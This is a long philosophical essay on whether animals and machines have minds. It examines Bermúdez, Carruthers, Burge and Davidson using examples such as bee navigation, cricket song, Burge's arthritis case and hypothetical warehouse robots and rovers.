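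The experimenters designed a harder task to test this last possibility. They hid one piece of apple in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups, then let the chimpanzee choose among all three. The single cup was certain to contain food, while each cup in the pair had a 1/2 probability of containing it. The chimpanzees chose the single cup in only 51% of trials. The experimenters took this for chance, which made them doubt that chimpanzees solve the two-cup task by logic. But an animal that picked one of the three cups at random would choose the single cup in 1/3 of trials. The figure would be 1/2 if the animal first picked a side at random and then a cup. Melis also objects that this task requires comparing probabilities, which excluding an empty cup does not, so failure at this task is weak evidence about whether chimpanzees can exclude an empty cup.

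None of this shows whether chimpanzees use contrary predicates, maps or ordinary negation. The simplest hypothesis might be that they reason as we do. In his review of the book for the London Review of Books, Fodor complained that it is extravagant to posit two fundamentally different kinds of mind when human babies, who have no language, grow into adults who do. Butterfill adds that the psychologist Renée Baillargeon designed her experiments to show that infants form and revise hypotheses much as older learners do, which Bermúdez's theory does not allow. This dispute has limited bearing on which systems have minds, because an ape that reaches for food in a cup where it has not seen any may be acting on a belief, however it reasoned.

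### Hoarders and salted peanuts

Fodor mainly objected to the definition of desire. He pointed out that eating ends an animal's hunger but need not end its search for food, because the animal may also be hoarding. A desire is satisfied by whatever would end it, which may not be what ends the behaviour. He noted that the psychologist Clark Hull had proposed a similar definition of drives around 1950. Critics had replied that someone who wants salted peanuts wants to eat them, but eating them makes her reach for more.

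Aguilera Dreyse thinks the hoarding example fails. If the animal is gathering food to store, it desires a full store and will stop gathering when it has one. Bermúdez also limited his definition to "relatively simple desires", such as the desire for food, where we can see when the associated behaviour stops.

This reply works if we already know which desire the animal is acting on. A squirrel that is both hungry and hoarding searches in the same way for both reasons. We can separate the two desires by experiment, for example by feeding the squirrel and watching whether it keeps collecting nuts. But then we are testing the hypothesis that there are two desires inside the squirrel, as Fodor thought we should, rather than identifying the desire by what ends the behaviour.

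The peanut example is a bigger problem for Bermúdez because the desire for peanuts is as simple as desires get. Only an empty bowl reliably ends the eating, but nobody eats peanuts because they want an empty bowl. He could reply that each peanut satisfies one desire and arouses another. That may well be true, but we can't learn it by watching when someone stops eating.

Fodor traced these difficulties to a general mistake. Bermúdez wanted criteria for deciding which thoughts to attribute to an animal, but Fodor argued that a theory of what thoughts are need not supply them, just as string theory need not explain how to detect strings. Fodor called the approach a kind of behaviourism. That is unfair in one respect, because Bermúdez treats beliefs and desires as inner causes of behaviour, not patterns in it. But Fodor is right that the end of a behaviour is at best evidence of what a creature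 wanted.

### A record that serves many desires

Aguilera Dreyse's own objection concerns beliefs. An insect that tracks its position may store the distance and direction of one stretch of its flight. It can use this record to return to the nest, find the food again or work out a new route to either. Because the record isn't tied to any particular desire, he concludes that success semantics can't give it a content.

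The definition can handle this because it refers to the various desires associated with a belief. The insect will succeed in reaching food only if the record is correct and the food is still there, and it will succeed in getting home only if the record is correct and the nest is still there. Both conditions require the record to be correct. Considering several desires makes the content easier to identify because it rules out circumstances that matter to only one of them.

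However, the record guides the insect only together with other records, and the condition for success belongs to the whole combination. To find out what one record contributes, we have to know how the insect combines them. Bermúdez explained animal reasoning without relying on the structure of the states involved, so he did not explain how those states combine.

### Seeing what to do

The same gap appears in his account of decisions. He wrote that "Deciding is not simply selecting. It is selecting for a reason", and he required the creature to choose based on what its possible actions would lead to. People can do this by estimating how good and how likely each outcome is. Bermúdez thought that animals can't make these estimates. Drawing on Gibson, he proposed that they perceive the options and their results, and see which is better.

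Fodor admitted that he did not know what Gibson's talk of picking up affordances means, and guessed that Bermúdez and Gibson did not know either. Aguilera Dreyse puts the complaint more usefully, arguing that perceiving two possible outcomes does not explain how an animal chooses between them. Some mechanism has to combine the outcomes with the animal's desires and memories, and Bermúdez does not describe one.

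Turvey, Shaw and colleagues defended Gibson against Fodor and Pylyshyn by arguing that laws connect the light that reaches an animal with what its surroundings allow it to do, so that the animal could perceive its opportunities directly. This defence doesn't help Bermúdez much, because if such laws explained what an animal does, there would be a lawlike link from input to output, and his first condition would exclude the behaviour. He can use Gibson's account only for the part of a decision that concerns the present scene. For example, the zebra may see that the slope offers a way down, but not that the lion is absent.

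Carruthers objects that Bermúdez demands too much. Rats meet the requirement, because experiments show that they are sensitive to what their actions cause. Apes and ravens that use tools meet it too. But a bird that chooses the nearer of two food stores may not, because it need not represent its flying as the cause of anything. Carruthers compares the bird to a thirsty person who remembers that there is beer in the fridge and walks there. She combines her goal with a location, without thinking of walking as something that will cause her to have a drink. It would still be odd to deny that she decided to go. Carruthers adds that people seldom calculate expected benefits either, and mostly rely on rules of thumb, so they differ less from animals than Bermúdez supposed.

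### A robot that plans ahead

A machine can satisfy even the demanding version. Imagine a warehouse robot that has 30 units of charge left and uses one unit per metre. One charger is 12 metres away along a corridor, and another is 20 metres away in a different direction. An hour ago the robot's sensors registered a crate in the corridor, and the detour around it is 26 metres long. The program predicts how much charge will be left on arrival:

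- the near charger, by the detour: 30 − 26 = 4
- the far charger: 30 − 20 = 10

The robot drives to the far charger. If its memory contained no record of the crate, the first figure would be 30 − 12 = 18, and it would drive to the near one. The corridor is out of view in both cases, so current sensor readings do not determine where the robot goes. Its stored map, the record of the crate and its target together produce the choice. The record can be wrong, since someone may have taken the crate away.

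So the robot meets all three conditions, even though its program links input to output by strict rules if "input" covers everything its sensors have ever registered. Human brains may be just as lawful on that scale, and Bermúdez did not mean his conditions to depend on brains being less lawful.

The robot can also do what the zebra does. Its map marks each corridor as "blocked" or "clear", which are contraries, and it could learn that a corridor is blocked when the loading bay door is open. Telling causes from coincidences takes only a little more. A robot that could open the door itself would find that no crates appear when it does, because the door and the crates both depend on deliveries.

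Success semantics fits the robot about as well as it fits an animal, and the same problem arises in both cases. Docking ends the robot's behaviour, so its "desire" is to charge. But driving to the far charger satisfies that desire whether or not there is a crate in the corridor. The robot's record has content about the crate only if the robot's aim is to arrive with as much charge as possible, and docking ends the behaviour with either aim. Engineers can find out which aim the robot has by reading its program, but a zebra that walks to the nearer of two watering holes has no program to read.

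Unlike the zebra, the robot explicitly compares predicted outcomes, which Bermúdez thought animals without language cannot do. Its program also contains "if" and "not", although the robot speaks no language and has no thoughts about thoughts. Bermúdez could deny that running such a program is inferring, but the robot also meets the lower standard he set for animals.

Bermúdez, then, has to add something to exclude the robot. One candidate is a principle of economy from his earlier work, that we should appeal to representational states only where no simpler, mechanistic explanation will do. Engineers can explain everything the robot does mechanistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*, in setting out the case for animal thought, makes the matching assumption that nobody will explain animals' behaviour in non-psychological terms. Whether the zebra has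 a mind would then depend on what neuroscience comes to explain. But as with Peter and his umbrella, a mechanistic explanation need not exclude a psychological one. Nor is the full program obviously simpler than saying that the robot has gone the long way because it takes the corridor to be blocked.

Another possible requirement is that the reasons be the creature's own. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have reasons of their own within a narrow range of situations, provided that their states work together as a whole and that they can make mistakes. The robot seems to meet both conditions within its warehouse. Bermúdez could reply that the robot's aims come from engineers while the zebra's come from its needs, but this reply runs into the same difficulties that Dretske has with trained robots and Burge has with life.

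Bermúdez's most promising way to separate the robot from the zebra is a distinction he drew himself. In *Non-Conceptual Content*, Bermúdez (1995) argued that states can have content even in information-processing systems inside a creature that nobody regards as thinkers, such as the early stages of vision. He could say that the robot's record of the crate is a state of this kind. It is about the corridor and can be wrong about it, but the robot is not a subject who believes that the corridor is blocked. The belief about the lion, by contrast, belongs to the zebra as a whole. He would then need to explain what makes a state belong to the whole creature and not just to a system within it. Acting on predicted consequences cannot be the explanation, because the robot already does that.

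## Carruthers: a belief and desire architecture

Peter Carruthers argued that whether a creature is a thinker depends on how its internal states are organised, not on how well it reasons about consequences. In *On Being Simple Minded* (2004), he argued that honeybees and ants have minds because they form beliefs and desires and act on the two together, much as we do. He did not require a creature to speak, weigh its reasons or be conscious.

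### From perception to action

In this architecture, perception feeds the systems that form beliefs. Bodily states such as hunger, along with perception, feed the systems that form desires. Beliefs and desires together determine which of its possible actions the creature performs, and perception guides the details of the movement. In *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), Carruthers developed this into the view that an animal has several systems of each kind, which evolved to deal with different problems.

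Carruthers required beliefs and desires to be distinct states inside the creature, with parts that correspond to what they are about and that affect what the creature does. In *Invertebrate Minds*, he gives the example of someone who decides not to water his new plants because he believes that it will rain here today. If he believed that it would rain here next week, he would probably decide differently. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, even if describing it as wanting the room to be warm and believing that it is cold helps us predict what it will do. Its dial and metal strip may be separate states, but neither has parts of the kind Carruthers required.

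Suppose that a honeybee in the hive learns from another bee's dance about some flowers. Its decision to fly there goes through these steps:

1. From the dance and a taste of what the dancer is carrying, the bee forms the belief that there is nectar 200 metres from the hive, in a direction 30° west of the sun.
2. It also believes that it is at the hive.
3. The state of its body and the conditions around it produce a desire for nectar.
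4. The beliefs and the desire together select a flight of 200 metres at 30° west of the sun.

Once the bee has filled its stomach, it wants to be at the hive and believes it is at the flowers. The same belief about where the nectar lies now leads it to fly in the opposite direction, 200 metres at 30 + 180 = 210° west of the sun. (This example ignores the sun's movement, which bees also correct for.) Carruthers thinks a creature can have a mind with only a few dozen types of desire and a few thousand types of belief.

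The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues set a higher standard for desire. They found that rats press a lever for a food more when hungry than when nearly full only if they have already eaten that food while hungry. Rats apparently have to learn that a food is worth more to them when they are hungry. Dickinson held that a creature has beliefs and desires only if it learns the value of its goals and represents what its actions cause. Carruthers replied that rats have to learn which foods are worth having because they eat so many different things. A bee may be born with a desire for nectar and still combine it with what it has learned about where nectar is. This is a good reply, since a person's thirst is a real desire even though she was born with it.

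### The cricket and the bee

Male crickets sing to attract mates, but their singing also attracts predators and parasitic flies. Some males therefore stay silent near a singer and intercept the females that approach. If the singers disappear, a silent male may begin to sing. Carruthers accepts that some mechanism in the cricket must take into account the cricket's size and condition, the proportion of males singing nearby and the loudness of their songs. He still denies that the cricket acts on beliefs and desires, because the computation only triggers one of two inborn routines.

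Carruthers takes the same view of an Australian digger wasp that builds a tower three times its body length over its nest, then adds a bell-shaped cover. If an experimenter buries the tower in sand while the wasp is building it, the wasp builds higher. If the experimenter buries it after the wasp has started on the bell, the wasp doesn't notice and finishes a useless bell that is half on the ground. Perception guides each stage, but the wasp seems to have no overall goal to check the result against.

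Unlike the cricket's mechanism, a bee's knowledge of a place is not tied to one routine. If a creature has 4 goals and remembers 100 places, and any goal can combine with any place, its 104 stored states can produce 400 different flights. But if a cricket used the songs it heard to avoid rivals as well as to find females, the same information would serve two goals. Carruthers doesn't say how many goals are enough, so the line is less sharp than it looks.

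### Two legs of a flight

The clearest evidence of path integration comes from desert ants. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (Egelhaaf and Lindemann, 2025) reports that ants moved by experimenters still walk the line that would have led them home. An ant judges direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance from its steps.

Carruthers points out that conditioning can't explain the walk home, because the ant may never have taken that path before. By his own standard, however, the walk is not yet evidence of belief, because a running total that only takes the ant home serves a single goal, like the information in the cricket.

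For a flying bee, the sum works like this. Suppose it flies 300 metres north, turns, flies 200 metres in a direction 60° east of north, and finds flowers. Its position relative to the hive is

north: 300 + 200 × cos 60° = 400 metres

east: 200 × sin 60° ≈ 173 metres

so the flowers lie at a distance of

√(400² + 173²) ≈ 436 metres

in a direction whose tangent is 173/400, or about 23° east of north. To get home, the bee should fly 436 metres at 23° west of south.

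Researchers can use the honeybee's waggle dance to check whether bees do this sum. A returning forager dances a figure of eight on the vertical comb, in the dark. The angle between the central run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. At noon in the northern hemisphere, a run 30° to the right of vertical means 30° west of south. The farther away the food is, the longer the central run lasts.

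If the bee integrates its path, its dance should indicate 436 metres. In detour experiments, which began with Karl von Frisch, bees' dances indicated the direction of the straight line to the food but the distance they had actually flown, which in this example is 500 metres. Egelhaaf and Lindemann conclude that the evidence for path integration in flying insects is weak. Bees judge distance by how fast the scene moves across their eyes. That speed also depends on how close the objects are, so bees that fly through a narrow patterned tunnel dance as if they had flown much farther. Egelhaaf and Lindemann suggest that bees improve these rough estimates over repeated trips and also rely on landmarks.

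This weakens one of Carruthers's examples but not his main argument. That argument depends on whether a bee can use its record of where the flowers are for several goals, regardless of how it arrives at that record.

### Bees on the radar

Biologists can track a single bee across open country by attaching a small transponder to it and using harmonic radar. In one experiment, they caught bees that had just followed a dance and released them up to about 300 metres from the hive. Most of the bees flew roughly the direction and distance that would have taken them from the hive to the food, and then searched. A bee could do this by treating the dance as an instruction, without any belief about where the food was.

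*The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes better evidence from an experiment with trained bees. Researchers caught bees leaving a familiar feeder and carried them in a dark box to another part of the area the bees had explored. When released, the bees first flew as if they were still at the feeder and heading home. They then searched for a while, and finally flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, though they could see neither place when they set off on this last flight. Bees can therefore head for different goals from the same unexpected position, as Carruthers's account predicts.

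Researchers dispute whether this takes a mental map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most agree that a map must at least place several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two of them. A bee might instead remember the direction and distance from each familiar landmark to a few important places. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, Menzel (2023) argues for a map-like memory, but the experiments in *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* could not distinguish between the two kinds of memory. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that walking bumblebees can keep several such directions and distances in long-term memory at once and recall them at a familiar place. Carruthers can accept either answer, since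 separate records would still be beliefs on his account if the bee could use them to serve different desires.

### Could separate mechanisms do it all?

Carruthers considered a rival explanation, that a bee has a separate mechanism for each task, which turns stimulation into behaviour without any shared beliefs. There would be one each for scouting, flying home, returning to food, deciding whether to dance and following a dance. He called this "wildly implausible" because all five would have to repeat much the same demanding computation of distance and direction.

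Some recent work suggests that this computing may take fewer resources than he thought. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) describe a small drone they built. It first makes a short flight near its base, collecting pictures that train a neural network to estimate the direction and distance home from what the camera sees. The drone can then fly far away, return by path integration and use the network to correct the error that has built up. With a 3.4-kilobyte network, it ended within half a metre of its base on every flight of 30 to 110 metres. It did the same on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy conditions, using a 42-kilobyte network.

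Five separate networks, at 3.4 kilobytes each, would take up only 17 kilobytes. A drone's memory differs from a bee's brain, but Carruthers's argument about the resources that separate networks would need now requires figures he did not provide. However, the drone learns the way to only one place. To behave like the displaced bees that visited the feeder first, it would need a second network, for the feeder, and a mechanism for choosing between the two.

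Ants may also be doing something simpler than it appears. In one experiment, ants learned a route by using how much of a shape lay to the left of the centre of their view, which seems to require measuring the whole scene. In *Lateralised memory networks may explain the use of higher-order visual features* (2025), Filippi, Knight and colleagues propose that memory networks divided between the two sides of the brain could explain this behaviour.

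Behaviour inside the hive is harder to explain by separate mechanisms. The biologist Thomas Seeley studied foragers whose nectar source had run out the evening before. The next morning a few of them checked it from time to time, while the rest waited near the dancers and flew out only when a dance indicated nectar at their old site. Carruthers concluded that the waiting bees remember that there was nectar at that location and update this belief when they see the dance. At the least, they must store a location without flying to it and compare it with the one in the dance. A mechanism that turned every dance directly into a flight could not do this.

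He also cited reports that bees ignore dances for a feeder on a boat in the middle of a lake, as though they knew that no flowers grow there. This evidence is less secure, because a 2008 study in which Seeley took part found that bees do not reject dances for such implausible places.

### From "not conditioning" to "mental"

Aguilera Dreyse objects that Carruthers moves too quickly from the claim that neither conditioning nor inborn routines explain bees' behavior to the claim that bees have minds. This inference is the "false dilemma" again, because it leaves out the possibility that bees compute without having minds.

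The charge is not quite fair, because Carruthers's treatment of the cricket shows that he recognises mindless computing. He claims that one particular organisation of computing makes a mind, and that bees have it. Aguilera Dreyse answers that the next step up from the cricket is simply a computer, not a mind. He compares the cricket to old electronic calculators, which fall short of his standard because they aren't programmable.

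He is inconsistent about this. Elsewhere in the thesis he counts wasps as computers because they store, delete and transform information and choose between alternative steps to find their way. But by his own account, a wasp cannot use this ability even to change its rigid way of dragging food into its nest, so there is no more reason to think the wasp programmable than the cricket. On the broader, mechanistic account of computing, both insects compute. He could reply that the wasp keeps and updates a record while the cricket may only respond to present conditions. That difference is real, but a calculator with a memory key also keeps and updates a record.

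Carruthers also argued that philosophers should defer to scientists, who regularly describe animals as having states that carry information and states that set goals. Aguilera Dreyse replied that the scientists may be making the same leap, and that some comparative psychologists advise assuming as little as possible about what animals represent. Recent work on bees supports this caution. Menzel writes that bees "expect" landscape features they have learned, but Egelhaaf and Lindemann explain much of the same behaviour in terms of compass directions and distances, without mentioning beliefs.

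### Does the rover want anything?

Aguilera Dreyse's main counterexample is again the Mars rover, which he says appears to run something like Carruthers's architecture. Whether the rover has that architecture depends on how its goals interact with its information.

Suppose engineers send a rover a destination, and its program plans a route by combining the destination with a map of obstacles made from camera pictures. Changing the destination alone would change the route, and so would adding a boulder to the map. The destination and the map are separate states, and each has parts that matter, since changing a single coordinate can change the route. So the rover's goals and information interact much as Carruthers requires.

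The rover fits Carruthers's architecture less well in the source of its goals. In that architecture, bodily states and perception produce desires, but the rover receives most of its destinations by radio. A program that simply stops the wheels when the battery is low would not give it such desires, because that is a trigger like the cricket's. This difference gives Carruthers some reason to reject the example, and Aguilera Dreyse doesn't discuss it.

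This doesn't help Carruthers for long, because engineers can easily add what is missing, and his description doesn't exclude the resulting robot. The warehouse robot that chose between two chargers could have one program that sets the goal of reaching a charger when its power runs low, and another that sets the goal of reaching a shelf when its sensors detect an empty one. The robot would use the same map for both goals. When they conflicted, it could compare how low its battery was with how urgently the shelf needed filling, somewhat as scout bees weigh the size, dampness and distance of possible nest sites.

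Aguilera Dreyse thinks it goes against common sense to credit such machines with minds. But Carruthers acknowledges that most people don't believe insects have minds either, and he doesn't regard that as an objection to his view, so he can't use popular opinion to exclude the robot. His most consistent reply would be to accept that it has a very simple mind. He already challenges anyone who wants to add a condition, such as consciousness, to show that our idea of belief and desire requires it.

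Aguilera Dreyse takes up that challenge by arguing that a process can have the form of practical reasoning without being reasoning, and that what the bee and the robot lack is integration across the whole creature. He also proposes a more precise test, based on how freely a creature can combine its thoughts.

### How freely must thoughts combine?

The philosopher Gareth Evans introduced the generality constraint in 1982. If someone can think that *a* is *F*, he argued, she must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* she can think about. Someone who can think about 3 things and 4 properties should be able to think 3 × 4 = 12 such thoughts. Evans left out combinations that make no sense, such as "Caesar is prime". He also conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that our own thinking only approximates.

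Bees seem to fall well short of it. A scout can represent where each of two possible nest sites lies relative to the hive, but Carruthers doubts that any bee represents where one site lies relative to the other. He replied in 2004 that a creature may be able to have a thought it never has. People, for example, could have thought that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, though presumably nobody did until philosophers used it as an example. The comparison is weak because a person can have this thought as soon as someone mentions it, whereas bees, as Carruthers himself allowed, may lack the inferences they would need to relate one site to another.

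Food sources are a better example for him. If a bee knows there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive and pollen 500 metres north of it, subtraction puts the pollen 300 metres north of the nectar. *Navigation outside of the box* reports that radar has shown bees taking shortcuts between feeders as well as back to the hive. This suggests bees can relate some places directly to each other, whether or not they do so with nest sites.

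Carruthers also rejected the full constraint. He argued that people can combine any of their concepts because they can suppose things they don't believe, as when a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. Supposing is useful only to a creature that already has beliefs and makes plans, so the ability to combine everything can't be what first gives a creature a mind. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, therefore defended a weaker version. If a creature can think that *a* is *F*, there need only be some other concepts *G* and *b* that it could have and could use to think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. Bees easily pass this test. His earlier version, in *Invertebrate Minds*, was slightly stricter because it required the creature to already have those other concepts.

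Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, objects that a fixed mechanism with a few combinable parts would also pass Carruthers's test. He also sees a problem with the specialised systems that Carruthers thinks make up an animal's mind. Suppose a bee's system for recognising flowers can represent green, yellow and red, but its navigation system can represent only green and yellow. The bee could then think that a flower is red but not that the hive is red. And if each system has its own way of representing yellow, the bee uses two different abilities to think of a yellow flower and a yellow hive, whereas Evans required the same ability in both thoughts.

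The example is invented, and it doesn't affect a bee that uses the same record of a location to fly out and to fly home. But the objection may apply to people too. *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that no mind made up mostly of specialised systems, including the mind as Carruthers models it, could satisfy the generality constraint. If that is right, anyone who accepts his model must give up either the full constraint or the claim that people have concepts.

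In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau explain why this dispute is hard to settle. A version of the constraint must specify how many combinations a thinker must manage, what it takes to be able to have a thought, and what having one involves. The constraint is implausible if all three requirements are strict and trivial if all three are lax. Carruthers's 2009 version is close to trivial because it covers only some of the concepts the creature could have. Meeting it is enough to show that a state has parts, which is what his architecture needs, but not that the state is a thought.

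But demanding more combinations would not exclude machines. If the warehouse robot's map covers 10 corridors and marks each as blocked or clear, the robot can store all 10 × 2 = 20 combinations. Because it has so few concepts to combine, it meets even the strict demand for every combination, which people meet only approximately. Evans can exclude the robot only by appealing to his view that having a thought involves knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. We can't tell from the robot's table or the bee's flights that either has this knowledge.

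## Language and community as conditions of thought

Evans held that having a thought involves knowing what it would be for the thought to be true. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, held that a thinker can acquire this knowledge only by communicating with others. If both are right, bees, dogs and newborn babies have no thoughts.

It is easy to confuse this view with two weaker ones. The three claims are:

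- A community helps to determine what a thinker's words and thoughts are about.
- Some kinds of thought require a public language.
- Nothing outside a community of speakers can think.

Someone who accepts only the two weaker claims can still hold that a bee has a mind. Only the claim that nothing outside a community can think sets a condition for having a mind, and none of the five authors requires a system to belong to a community to have one. Burge and Bermúdez each defend one of the weaker claims, but both hold that some creatures without language have minds. Fodor and Dretske base content on how an individual's states are connected with its surroundings, and Carruthers explicitly rejects Davidson's condition as too demanding.

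### Arthritis in the thigh

The best-known argument that other people help to determine what someone thinks comes from Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*. It goes as follows:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
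2. Now imagine that the same man has lived in a different community. Until he speaks to the doctor, his body, his sensations and the words he hears and utters are exactly the same. But in this community, doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. He therefore has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true.
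4. The man himself, considered apart from other people, is the same in both cases. So the difference in what he believes comes from how those around him use the word.

When the doctor corrects him, the man gives up his belief that he has the same disease in his thigh as in his wrists. This suggests that he meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it. If he had always had a private notion that covered thighs and had simply given it the wrong name, the doctor would have corrected only his vocabulary, and he could have kept the belief.

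In *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, McKinsey denies that the arthritis example shows that the content of every belief depends on the social environment. The argument from this example relies on a man who lets others correct his use of a word, so it doesn't apply to a bee's record of where the nectar is. The man also has beliefs in both communities, so the argument concerns which thoughts he has and assumes that he can think.

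### Thinking about thoughts

Peter sees drops on the window and believes that it is raining. If he then remembers his neighbour's hose and asks himself whether the drops are good evidence of rain, he is thinking about his own belief. Bermúdez holds that only creatures with a public language can do this. Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*, set out his argument in nine steps, which we can shorten to six:

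1. In the relevant cases, someone consciously takes one thought as the object of another.
2. She must therefore represent the first thought in a form that is available to consciousness, and the only candidates are sentences and images.
3. This form must reveal how the thought is built up from its parts.
4. Sentences reveal this, but images do not.
5. If the brain computes in an inner code, or "language of thought", as Fodor believes, the sentences of that code are not available to consciousness.
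6. So she can think about her thoughts only by putting them into sentences of a public language, usually in silent inner speech.

Bermúdez also used this conclusion to argue that animals cannot make proper inferences, because applying "if" or "not" to whole thoughts involves thinking about those thoughts. Aguilera Dreyse objects that a system can follow a rule of inference without representing the rule or its own steps. Carruthers makes a similar point about decisions. Suppose someone wants to keep dry, believes that she will if she takes an umbrella, and so takes one. Her reasoning is about umbrellas and keeping dry, and she need not think about her own desires or beliefs.

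Carruthers accepts that conscious reflection may require language, but he denies that this shows that all thinking about thoughts does. He adds that some people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still think about thoughts. Bermúdez had argued that whenever we consciously examine our thoughts, we find sentences of a public language. Fodor replied in the London Review of Books that introspection is a poor guide to how the mind works, so our thoughts may still be available to further thought in the inner code. He also asked how children could learn to talk if thinking about thoughts required language. To learn that people use "it's raining" to communicate the thought that it is raining, a child apparently has to think about a thought before she has the words for it.

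Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, replies that his claim covers only conscious thinking about thoughts, and that any unconscious kind is a different subject. This answers much of Carruthers's and Fodor's criticism but makes the claim much narrower.

Bernués and Jorba cite experiments against even the narrower claim. In one, children aged two and a half to four and a half showed how sure they were of a memory by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character, although inner speech usually develops at about six or seven. In another, adults did no worse than other people at judging whether arguments were valid while they repeatedly counted aloud, which should prevent inner speech. In a third, adults watched silent cartoons while repeating words from their headphones, and still worked out what the characters believed.

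Bermúdez suspects that such experiments reveal simpler abilities that resemble thinking about thoughts, such as knowing what someone can see. He may be right about some of them, but judging whether an argument is valid is one of his own main examples of thinking about thoughts. He has a better answer to the counting experiment, because the people in it were given the arguments in sentences, and he accepts that spoken or written sentences can serve the same purpose as inner speech. The cartoons are harder for him to explain because they contained no words.

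However, everyone in these experiments already had some language, and people with aphasia usually had one before their injury. The results therefore cast doubt on the idea that we think about thoughts by means of inner speech, but they leave open whether a creature that had never had a language could think about thoughts. On Bermúdez's view such a creature could still have a mind, since he credits many animals with beliefs about the world. Aguilera Dreyse points out that if Bermúdez's separate account of animal belief fails, he is left with belief-desire explanation for language users only, which he wrote the book to avoid.

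### Being wrong and knowing it

Davidson set a higher standard for thought of any kind. He imagined designing a robot to survive on its own in difficult terrain, with senses, defences and the ability to learn. He said that its mistakes would be mistakes only from our point of view, because we gave it its purpose. An earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food either, since it has only responded to a stimulus. By contrast, a man who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none is surprised and realises that things are not as he thought.

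Surprise of this kind requires the concept of error, or the idea that how things are may differ from how one takes them to be. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs Davidson's argument in roughly these steps:

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must have the concept of error.
3. A creature has the concept of error only if something in its experience and behaviour gives it a use for that concept.
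4. Only communication with someone who shares its language does so.
5. So only a creature that communicates, or has communicated, has beliefs.

Davidson supported the fourth step with an analogy. A surveyor can find out how far away a tree is without walking to it, by measuring a baseline and the angle between that line and the tree from each end. If the baseline is *b* and the angles are *α* and *β*, the tree's distance from the line is

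*b* × sin *α* × sin *β* / sin(*α* + *β*)

If someone sights a tree from both ends of a 100-metre baseline, and both angles are 45°, the tree is 50 metres from the baseline. Davidson wrote that if he were bolted to the earth, he could give no content to the question of how far away many objects were. He thought that someone with only her own view of the world would also be unable to make sense of asking whether that view was correct. She would need another person's viewpoint as well, with language as the baseline between them. Davidson offered this analogy as an aid to persuasion and admitted that it was not a proof.

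The first step excludes animals and is hard to accept. A belief is false if things are not as it represents them, whether or not the believer has any idea of falsehood. Davidson demanded more because, if sorting things were enough for having concepts, we would have to credit earthworms with the concept of the edible, and even sunflowers with the concepts of day and night. This is a good reason to deny that sunflowers have concepts. But many animals do much more than sunflowers without having the concept of belief, and these examples don't show why none of them can have beliefs.

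### Where two lines cross

Davidson also used triangulation to explain what thoughts are about. When Peter sees a cow, his response has many causes. They include the pattern on his retina, the light, the cow and the cow's parents. Other theorists looked for something in Peter or his past that picks out the cow. Davidson thought that nothing about a single creature could do this, and added a second one:

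1. Peter and a child both respond to the cow, and each responds in a similar way on other occasions when there is a cow.
2. Each of them also notices and responds to the other's response.
3. Different light reaches Peter and the child, so if we trace the causes back from each of them, the two chains meet only at the cow.
4. The cow is therefore what they are both responding to and, if their exchange amounts to communication, what they are thinking about.

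Ludwig replies that the two causal chains continue beyond the cow. His example is two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching the news. The television screen is a common cause of their responses, but so are the signal, the studio and the event that the cameras filmed. Similarly, the cow's parents are a common cause of what Peter and the child do. A second person helps to rule out causes nearer than the cow, but not those farther back.

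Davidson might choose the nearest cause that the two responses share. This gives the right answer for the cow but the wrong one for the news, where the nearest shared cause is the screen but the viewers may be talking about an earthquake.

It is also unclear why the two viewpoints must belong to different creatures. A rover with two cameras can work out where two lines of sight cross, and Burge's perceptual constancies allow a single animal to respond to a distant object despite changes in stimulation. Davidson could say that such a system may locate an object but has no idea that it could be wrong about it. But then he needs the argument about error to exclude the rover, since the rover meets the geometric condition.

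### Infants, dogs and a lifelong solitary thinker

On Davidson's view, babies have no thoughts until they begin to communicate, so Fodor's question about how a child learns to talk applies even more strongly to him. Davidson answered that thought, language and knowledge of other people develop together. He saw a continuum between creatures without thought and those with it, and little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. An adult can correct a child who calls an aeroplane a bird long before the child fully understands what it is to be wrong. This is a believable account of how children come to think as adults do, but it gives up the sharp boundary that the argument from error seemed to provide.

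Davidson discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. We would naturally say the dog believes the cat is up that tree, but Davidson doubted this because the concepts we use to describe the belief are connected to many others that the dog seems to lack. For instance, to wonder whether one is seeing a black snake, one must believe many things about snakes, such as that they are animals and have no feet.

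Ludwig answers that our words may be too precise for what the dog thinks. He compares this with measuring temperature, where we can choose to call the same air 20 °C or 68 °F without changing how warm it is. Similarly, several descriptions of the dog's belief may be equally good. If we explain the dog's behavior by a mistaken belief, we have also identified a point of view other than our own without sharing a language with the dog. Davidson can't reply that only speakers have points of view, because that is what he was trying to prove.

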